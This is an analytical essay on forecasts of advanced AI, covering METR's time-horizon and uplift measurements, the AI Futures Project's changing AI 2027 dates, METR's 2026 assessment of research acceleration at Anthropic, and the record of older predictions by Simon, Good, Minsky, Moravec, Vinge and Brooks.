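METR found that the horizon doubled about every seven months across six years of models, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, growing about 3.3-fold each year. In January 2026, METR (2026) added more tasks and revised its estimates, mostly within the earlier margins of error. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the horizon for more recent models had been doubling about every three and a half months, or about tenfold a year.

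In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praised the care that went into the tasks, one of which is a payments program that takes experts almost 24 hours on average. But he thinks the premise is flawed. He gives circling the letter r in "strawberry" as an example of a task that should make people suspicious of the graph. A person does that in seconds, but language models were notorious for getting it wrong. The time an expert needs is at best a rough guide to how hard a task will be for a model.

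Fox replies in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the slope matters more than any single estimate, so it makes little difference whether a model's true horizon is 12 hours or 16. That is a good answer to measurement error, but it doesn't address all of Marcus's complaint. If the tasks leave out something that real jobs require, the horizon could keep doubling at a steady rate without AI getting much closer to doing those jobs.

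Turning the trend into a date also requires an endpoint. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, uses a milestone called Automated Coder (AC): AI good enough at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo had assumed that this takes an 80% success rate on tasks three years long. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that he cut the task length to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimate of four months per doubling of task length, the change moves the date only about six months earlier.

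The shape of the curve matters far more. In April 2026 the best model had an 80% time horizon of about 1.5 hours. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 10.4 doublings, which would last until October 2029 at a constant four months each. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, AI reaches a working year in July 2028 and tasks of any length within 40 months of April 2026. Kokotajlo's median for AC that April was mid-2028, so he was evidently assuming something like the second curve. With so few data points, the two curves are hard to tell apart until most of the forecast period has passed.

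The AI Futures Project concedes most of this. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) list both the unclear threshold and the disagreement about the curve as huge weaknesses of the method, and they aren't sure that any finite time horizon corresponds to AC.

### *AI 2027* and the "delay" of January 2026

The group became famous for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. *AI 2027* describes, month by month, how AI companies automate their coding and then their research, setting off an intelligence explosion in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Much of the timing came from extrapolating METR's time horizon.

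Neither the extrapolation nor most of the authors gave 2027 as a median. Eli Lifland, who worked on the model, later recalled that it put a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than AC, in December 2028. He chose 2030 as his own median to allow for mistakes in the model. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by co-author Scott Alexander, said at publication that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028. Others on the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. The team kept the scenario in 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning the team saw roughly a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

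In December 2025 the group replaced the original calculation with the AI Futures Model. Kokotajlo's median for AC was now late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. The following month several news outlets reported that the group had pushed back its forecast, which Antena 3 described as "The end is coming later."

The headlines compared the year of a deliberately fast scenario with a new median. Kokotajlo's median did move by about two years, from 2028 to around 2030. But the authors had never forecast 2027 in the sense the headlines assumed, and they have said repeatedly that the scenario was faster than their medians. Marcus had already treated an earlier remark by Kokotajlo the same way in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He added that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade, though a median of around 2030 leaves the odds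 close to even. The authors are partly to blame, because they put the year in the title.

In April 2026, three months after the headlines, both forecasters moved their dates for AC about a year and a half earlier, and their dates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) by a similar amount. They had estimated a shorter doubling time from METR's revised data and the newest models. They also gave some weight to the spread of coding agents and to researchers at AI companies who kept saying that automated research was near.

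| When published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | probably in 2027 | probably in 2027 |

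The last row is for a harder milestone than the three rows above it. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Lifland gave even odds of automated coding by January 2030, but by November he expected automated research more than two years before that date.

### The uplift calculation of August 2026

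Because of the trouble with time horizons, the group's August model relied mainly on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the gain is uplift minus 1, and this gain grows exponentially in the model.

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a gain that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 for AC. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19:

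$$\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1}=\log_2 19\approx 4.25 \text{ doublings}, \qquad 4.25\times 5\approx 21 \text{ months}.$$

If AC takes 21 months from August 2026, it arrives in May 2028. If the gain doubles every three and a half months instead, the wait falls to 15 months and AC arrives in November 2027.

Lifland and colleagues considered other values for each number. Changing one at a time and keeping the rest at Kokotajlo's medians gives these dates:

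| What changes | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Nothing | May 2028 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 2 months | end of April 2027 |
| Uplift is already 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.04 | end of April 2030 |
| AC requires an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 delays the predicted arrival by only four months, and this is the main advantage of the method over using time horizons. The predicted date depends much more on the present uplift and its doubling time, and the evidence for both is poor.

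The figure of 1.04 comes from a METR study that measured a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. The figure of 4 is an average from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026. Kokotajlo settled on 2, which is between those two figures.

The doubling time comes from the same kind of survey. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain above 1 therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. Correcting for Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, which was unusually good for its date, lengthened the doubling time to three and a half months. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who felt progress was slower.

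Kokotajlo accepts that employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but argues that this doesn't change the doubling time unless the bias has been growing. He is right if employees always exaggerate the gain by the same proportion, but they may not. Enthusiasm tends to rise when a company gets an impressive new model, and part of the measured growth then comes from employees exaggerating more.

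METR (2026) had raised further problems in a May review of Anthropic's February risk report. It thought the company's staff survey provided little evidence because of the small sample, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and METR's earlier finding that people answer such questions inaccurately.

Counting code looks more objective. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this figure in several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output. But his estimate assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, which is a strong assumption when code takes almost no effort to write. Some of his colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

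### Why three methods gave similar dates

Unlike the short calculation, the full AI Futures Model accounts for AI speeding up research, which leads to better AI sooner, and for changes in the supply of computing and researchers. The model also includes a third method for estimating when AC will arrive, which extrapolates the leading company's revenue to the level that AC would presumably bring in.

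Time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates. This struck Kokotajlo because he had guessed the inputs without working out the results, and he took the agreement as some reason for confidence.

It is fairly weak. One person chose all the inputs, and someone who expects AC in about two years will tend to find inputs plausible if they support that forecast. The group admits that it may have had this bias subconsciously, although its members mostly avoided looking at results while choosing inputs. All three trends also describe the same few models from the same few companies.

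The authors' own disagreement is a better guide to the uncertainty. These were their August forecasts for AC, after adjusting for what they thought the model missed:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

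Lifland and Halstead used the same model and data. Their medians are a little over two years apart, but their 90% dates are 40 years apart. Lifland moved his dates later because his earlier model had needed the same adjustment and because training data might run short. Halstead worried that AI's judgement and trustworthiness might improve more slowly than its technical skill and so slow overall progress. He thought the model's 70% chance of AC by January 2030 was too high and cut it to 60%.

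### How closely events followed *AI 2027*

The scenario makes many specific predictions, which its authors have compared with what happened. In April 2026 they judged that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August their estimate was roughly 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. Kokotajlo used the comparison as a further check on his forecast. AC would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

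Second Thoughts objected to the April figure because it came mostly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Progress on uplift, the measure that matters most for AI improving itself, was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. An author replied that the leading companies' revenue, then at 80% of the prediction, had since overtaken it. Revenue is harder to dismiss than benchmark scores, since customers presumably want the work they pay for, but it is weak evidence of whether AI speeds up AI research. Lifland and colleagues explained in August that uplift scored badly partly because they had since lowered their estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario.

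Other predictions for mid-2026 failed. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects and its leaders make computing power a national priority. As far as the authors could tell, this hadn't happened. The scenario also gives the leading American company good enough security to stop major criminal groups and disgruntled employees, but the authors doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had it. Their biggest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI. They did better on the gap between the two countries, predicting about six months when one index put it at four months.

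A single percentage doesn't show that the scenario was fairly accurate about how fast the technology would improve but less accurate about how people and governments would respond.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR used internal information from Anthropic to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR had access to performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, employee surveys, and interviews with about 15 employees.

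METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025 the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration, but that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the idea that other causes contributed. It found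 strong evidence in April that three of four capability measures had sped up, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it leaves out uncertainty about the method itself. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

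The 1.4 deserves more attention than it got. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had earlier considered why Anthropic's models had suddenly jumped ahead of the trend. He didn't think AI was yet making the company's researchers that much more productive. One alternative he considered was an unusually large increase in training compute, which METR has since ruled out as the explanation. Another was that Anthropic had been behind its rivals on the index and was catching up. If so, Anthropic would show a sharp acceleration and the industry as a whole a smaller one, which is roughly what METR found. METR says its estimate may be too high, partly because Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow.

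Staff gave far larger numbers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. With an uplift of 12, the calculation puts AC four months away. But staff also told METR that AI was mainly assisting researchers and not yet making fully autonomous contributions. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. People had put little effort into their answers, and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

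METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that helping other companies go faster would increase the risks METR worries about.

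That may well be a good reason for the redactions, but it doesn't make the estimate any easier to check. METR did negotiate the right to disclose when redactions affected its findings, which helps. Even with access to the evidence, METR's team disagreed about the results, and both they and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to fit the evidence together.

### The forecasts of November 2026

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as its historical pace, roughly the result of counting 80% of the extra speed. On this measure, events were five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*.

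So within a few months, AI's measured contribution to research had gone from far behind the scenario to well ahead of it. The two measures differ, since uplift measures people's productivity and the new figure measures the pace of progress. A 1.7-fold speed-up in progress is the larger achievement, because research also needs computing power for experiments, and making the staff 1.7 times as productive would therefore speed up progress by less than that. Even so, such a quick reversal suggests that the earlier measurements, the new one or both were badly off.

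In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose estimates had informed the August forecast, also expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The authors then estimated when SAR would arrive in several ways:

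| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing boost to research from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
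| A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, using only simulations with a 1.7x speed-up in November | February 2027 |

Most of the simple extrapolations ignore the extra speed that further automation would bring, so their dates may be too late. Davidson's may be too early, because his model assumes that software improvements alone can sustain an explosion, which is much of what people disagree about. The agreement between rows is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them rely on METR's report or on data from Anthropic, and would all be wrong if Anthropic's position is unusual.

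To get the final row's date of February 2027, the authors ran their existing model many times, discarded every run that didn't match the 1.7x speed-up, and took the median of the rest. Under Kokotajlo's August settings, this discards more than 96% of the runs. The method is a reasonable way to find out what the model implies if 1.7 is correct. But when a result is very unlikely under a model and the measurement could easily be wrong, the mismatch is also some evidence against the measurement. If METR's 1.4 is the better figure and AI causes 80% of the extra speed, AI's own contribution is about 1.3, which is at the top of Greenblatt's range and would have justified a much smaller revision. The date also moved later when the authors required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well.

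The authors looked for what had gone wrong with the model and reached no firm conclusion, but they did not simply adopt its February date. All of them now think that SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, which could do all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. The SAR forecast is about AI research alone, while the TED-AI forecast covers every field. A newspaper that reported "superhuman AI in 2027" would match what they think most likely for SAR, but their views on TED-AI arriving by then range from somewhat unlikely to somewhat likely. The Indian Express quotes OpenAI as aiming for a model that can do AI research by March 2028, which is later than the SAR forecast.

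### Could something hold progress back?

An extrapolation fails if progress runs into a limit that the past data don't show. METR looked for such limits in algorithms, data, and the computing needed for training and experiments, and found no evidence that any of them would stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of them changed several times as it learned more. Readers can't check the analysis because Anthropic removed it.

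The subtler worry is that the index's tasks, like the FrontierMath problems, have answers that a computer can check, whereas it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. There is some evidence that AI is getting better at choosing research directions too. Halstead cites preliminary results from the firm P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste. But the tasks in that test were also verifiable, so the results only partly address the worry.

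Halstead used a rule of thumb to account for delays that nobody has thought of. In a quarter of his simulations, he required at least six months between AC and TED-AI, even when the model predicted a shorter gap. The figures are guesses, but he was right to expect omissions. Until August, the group's model had left out the time needed to train a new AI system before anyone can benefit from a better algorithm. Adding this made very fast takeoffs less likely.

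### Dates that assume nobody slows down

Lifland and colleagues used to leave it unclear whether their forecasts allowed for governments or companies holding AI back. Their documentation implied that the forecasts did, but some of them had been assuming the opposite. In August they decided to forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and they also assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown for the November dates.

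A reader who wants to know what will actually happen also has to estimate the chance of a slowdown. Suppose someone sees a 60% chance of SAR by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it. The overall chance is then $0.75 \times 0.6 = 45\%$. The authors want AI companies to pause, but a pause would make their forecast impossible to score, as with Christiano's.

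UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei postponed the pretraining of Anthropic's next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building the model. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment. Dozens of engineers who had worked on making models more capable have moved to safety, security and monitoring.

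Smaller-scale research continues during the pause, and Amodei expects it to make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. The November forecasts exclude a substantial slowdown, but even a full six weeks would hardly count as one, since the simple extrapolations behind those forecasts differ by about a year. Amodei has said he will extend the pause if he isn't satisfied with the company's security by January.

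## Predictions whose dates have passed

People have been giving dates for human-level machines since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed, so we can check these forecasts, unlike those for 2027. The ones critics quote most often come from Herbert Simon, Allen Newell, I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec. Some were as wrong as their reputation suggests, but others were more cautious than the quoted line, and Minsky said he never made one of the forecasts attributed to him.

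| Who and when | Prediction | Due | What existed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | programs well below master level |
| Simon, 1960 | machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | programs that handled carefully simplified problems |
| Good, 1962 | machines set off an explosion in science | 1978 | the same |
| Good, 1965 | an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | 2000 | a chess champion that could only play chess |
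| Minsky, 1967 | the problem of AI "substantially solved" | about 1997 | the same |
| Moravec, 1988 | computing power for a humanlike machine, for $10 million | 2010 | more than enough power, but no humanlike machine |
| Vinge, 1993 | greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | still open |

### Simon, Newell and the chess champion

In a 1957 lecture written with Newell and published the next year, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion (unless the rules barred it), discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or statements about them. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of the lecture.

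Simon extrapolated from working programs, though he warned his audience that there were still very few of them. One, which he had built with Newell and J. C. Shaw, found proofs of theorems. Another learned to tell an O from an A, and others played a fair game of checkers or rudimentary chess.

In 1968 the strongest chess programs were still well below master level, according to The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so the chess forecast took forty years to come true instead of ten. The music forecast is hard to score because a judge whom Simon trusted already found a computer's compositions interesting in 1957.

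Early researchers also expected chess to matter more than it did. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources for many old AI forecasts, quotes a history of the field according to which the young scientists of the 1950s and 1960s believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human thought. Deep Blue played great chess but could do nothing else, which should worry anyone who now extrapolates from AI's success in mathematics to all other work.

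Simon also famously predicted that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work a man can do". Most lists date the prediction to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. He doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon wrote in the same passage that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as rough manual work and face-to-face services.

This defence is weaker than it looks, because comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, and people would have it somewhere even if machines were better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one. Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, presumably knew this. He predicted that people would still have jobs but that machines could do them, and the second prediction was wrong in both 1980 and 1985. The commercial successes of the mid-1980s were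 "expert systems", such as one that configured orders for new computers.

### Good's moving date

Good, a mathematician and wartime codebreaker, gave at least four dates in eleven years. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, or between about 1972 and 1989. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he named 1978. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the century ended. By 1970 he had moved to 1994, give or take ten years.

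He based his 1962 price estimate of $50 million to $5 billion on the number of neurons in the human cortex, which he put at ten billion, with perhaps a hundred branches each. He offered the date, 1978, only as a guess, "for what it is worth".

Good's 1965 essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought the first would probably be a vast artificial neural network that learned through positive and negative reinforcement, and that it would have to handle ordinary language very well.

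That is a fair outline of how companies build AI today, so Good was much more accurate about the method than about the date. "More probable than not" can also mean 51%, so the miss might count only a little against him. In 1962 he had also described what might happen if he was wrong. Machines would retrieve information, translate languages and write poetry at great speed, though most of it would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. Many people said much the same of the first chatbots built on large language models.

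### The quotation that Minsky denied

Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that he was convinced that "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" within a generation. He cited machines that played games and learned to play them, worked on abstract mathematical problems and dealt with expressions in ordinary language. A generation has no exact length, but if it is 30 years, his prediction came due in 1997. The miss damages his record as a forecaster far more than Good's miss damages his, because Minsky said he was convinced.

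In a 1970 *Life* magazine article, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later its powers would be incalculable.

Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe him. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot the article was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions, though it could barely navigate straight corridors. One of the robot's developers said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or out of context.

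Minsky later said he had actually agreed with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky saying this dates from 1981, after the disputed deadline had passed. Nobody can now establish what Minsky told Darrach. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions still lists the sentence as Minsky's, and the entry doesn't mention his denial.

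### Moravec and Vinge

Moravec based his dates on hardware speed. As *The Universal Robot* explains, he estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations per second to match the human retina, and scaled this up to ten trillion for the whole brain. In his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, he projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

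The archive lists Moravec as having predicted humanlike abilities by around 2010, but in his book that was the date for an expensive computer with enough power. He gave machines about 50 years to surpass people in every important way. The hardware came on time. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, noted that computers had reached the petaflop range, a hundred times Moravec's figure of ten trillion operations per second.

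Moravec had changed his estimate by then. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* he describes redoing the calculation by brain volume instead of number of neurons, which raised the requirement to 100 trillion. Computing costs had meanwhile fallen faster than he expected, so the date for the personal computer stayed at about 2030. But in *Rise of the Robots* he expected robot brains to start rivalling human intelligence only by 2050, about 20 years after the hardware was due.

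Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, also relied mainly on the hardware trend. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because someone had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. At a 1992 workshop, some experts put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while others thought they might be ten billion times too weak.

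In his abstract he wrote only "within thirty years", and the archive marks the prediction as false from 2023. That is a mistake, since his range in the full text runs to 2030, and he stood by the same range in 2010. He also wrote that if he was wrong, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because people couldn't automate the design of ever more complex chips, and nothing would ever "wake up". Hardware kept improving, so that sign of failure never appeared.

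### What 95 collected predictions show

Famous failed predictions are a poor sample because people remember them for having failed. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a broader sample of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for roughly human-level machines.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint if someone gave a range, and the stated year if they gave it a 50% chance. If someone dated only superintelligence, or only some partial AI, Armstrong used that date without correcting it. He had to interpret phrases like "within thirty years", which can mean either a range that starts now or a deadline.

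Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) put the arrival of AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, because only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

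Their best-known finding, that experts did no better than anyone else, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the data had no column for expertise. The pair had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority, and they agreed that this was a mistake. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec had each appeared on both sides of the comparison, and Darrach had counted as an expert. Armstrong then worked out new figures for people's actual fields:

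| Group | Put AI 10–25 years ahead | Put AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differed, although the numbers are small. The cluster is strongest among people who work on AGI, who may well have chosen the subject because they expected results soon. This doesn't show which group is more accurate, because most of the predicted dates had not arrived.

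AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* cuts the original 95 entries to 65, mainly by removing duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person. It also replaces Armstrong's single year for each prediction with two, one by which the person implied AI was more likely than not and one by which they implied it was less likely than not. Armstrong's rules could give "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" dates 50 years apart. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, but the groups had only 13 and 16 people.

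One remaining problem is that people who volunteer a prediction tend to name earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys, by less than a decade. AI Impacts (2015) adds that an earlier version of the dataset was somewhat biased because it ignored statements that AI would *not* arrive by a given year. Another problem is that the 65 predictions are less varied than they look. Muehlhauser counted 46 from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, or people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

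### "They were always wrong, so they are wrong now"

Optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. The collection that Muehlhauser examined has only three individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, and the AI boom of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems. This history weakens the common argument that today's forecasts are wrong because AI has been twenty years away for seventy years.

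Not everyone in the field shared this optimism. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

The argument has a deeper flaw, because until AGI arrives, every prediction of it that comes due must be wrong. Predictions that will prove right haven't come due, and nobody can yet show which ones are too late. The list of failures would therefore look the same today whether AGI was one year away or a hundred. For the same reason, Sarma and colleagues complain that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check anyone's calibration.

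Armstrong and Sotala made a version of this mistake. They saw that the failed predictions resembled the whole set and suspected that recent ones had the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all the ten-year predictions have failed, but only two-thirds of the twenty-year ones and one-third of the thirty-year ones. Ten-year predictions then make up half of the failures but only a third of the full set, even though people made the same mix of predictions each time. Failures should therefore be more short-term than the rest. If they aren't, the earlier predictions must have differed from the later ones.

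It can be reasonable to keep saying that AI is twenty years away. Someone who sees a 3.4% chance of AI arriving in any given year, if it hasn't arrived already, will always have a median forecast of 20 years. Sixty years without AI is substantial evidence against this view, though well short of proof, because the chance of that happening was $0.5^3$, or one in eight, on that view. The odds therefore shift by eight to one towards a rival who was sure AI would take longer than sixty years.

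One can also ask what the long wait implies if we know nothing else. Under a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, after $n$ years without an event, the chance that it happens in the next $m$ years is

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}.$$

Laplace's rule of succession, applied to the 70 years since the field began in 1956, gives a 10 in 81 chance, or about 12%, of AGI in the next ten years. The result depends on the starting year, and the rule treats 2026 as no different from 1966, which is absurd given what AI can now do. But even this calculation doesn't put the chance near zero, and it doesn't take into account how many predictions failed in the meantime.

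False alarms are evidence about the people who raised them and the methods they used. If forecasters say "twenty years" whatever the evidence, hearing it again is no reason to expect AI either soon or late. Simon's failure is evidence against extrapolating from a few demonstrations, and Moravec's experience is evidence against inferring machine intelligence from hardware trends. Musk's failed prediction for 2025 is a reason to trust his forecasts less. None of these is much evidence against a forecast based on measurements of how fast AI is improving, unless that forecast also assumes that success at measurable tasks will carry over to all other tasks. Many current forecasts assume something like that.

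AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) may offer the best overall judgement. It says that individual predictions must often be wrong by decades, because they disagree by decades, and that those from people selected for optimism are probably around twenty years too early. It adds that the predictions may still be informative when taken together.

### Rodney Brooks's "no earlier than"

Sceptics seldom give dates, but the roboticist Rodney Brooks does. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and spaceflight. For most items, he gave a year before which they would not happen. For some, he also gave a year by which they would, and he didn't expect a few before 2050. Brooks reviewed the list in mid-2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

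| Event | No earlier than | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Waymo served five in 2025 and planned ten by the end of 2026 |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | far off |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | 2027 | under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | 2028 | no solid demonstration of even one |
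| A robot that carries parcels from a van into a house | 2028 | no plausible demonstration |

None of these events came early, though many people in 2018 thought Brooks was being too gloomy. But "no earlier than" predictions are easier to get right, because they are wrong only if the event happens too soon. Brooks deserves most credit for the ten-city date, which was off by only about a year. The electric car date was safe by such a wide margin that it shows little skill, and he now calls it wildly optimistic himself. His "by" dates, which are wrong if the event comes late, have done worse. He had expected more than one suborbital tourist flight a week by 2026, and that won't happen.

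Brooks also judged seven predictions for 2026 to 2028 before they were due. He counted six as correct and the one about suborbital flights as too optimistic. He counted the two about robots as correct because nobody had made visible progress in at least eight of the ten years. He is very probably right, but AI's performance in mathematics in 2026 showed that progress can speed up in the final year before a deadline, even after years of little progress.

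Brooks's definitions need the same scrutiny as Son's or Musk's. He said that no driverless taxi service would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points in a major US city before 2032. On an ordinary reading, Waymo already does, but Brooks objects that remote staff can tell its cars to ignore a dead traffic light, and that gig workers come to shut doors that passengers leave open. His objection is reasonable, since companies had promised cars that drove themselves. But most people would call a taxi with nobody at the wheel driverless, and Brooks counts Waymo's service when he judges his fifty-city prediction, which is right whether or not the service counts. He makes a similar reservation about flying cars, because the companies now using that name are building electric helicopters that can't drive on a road.

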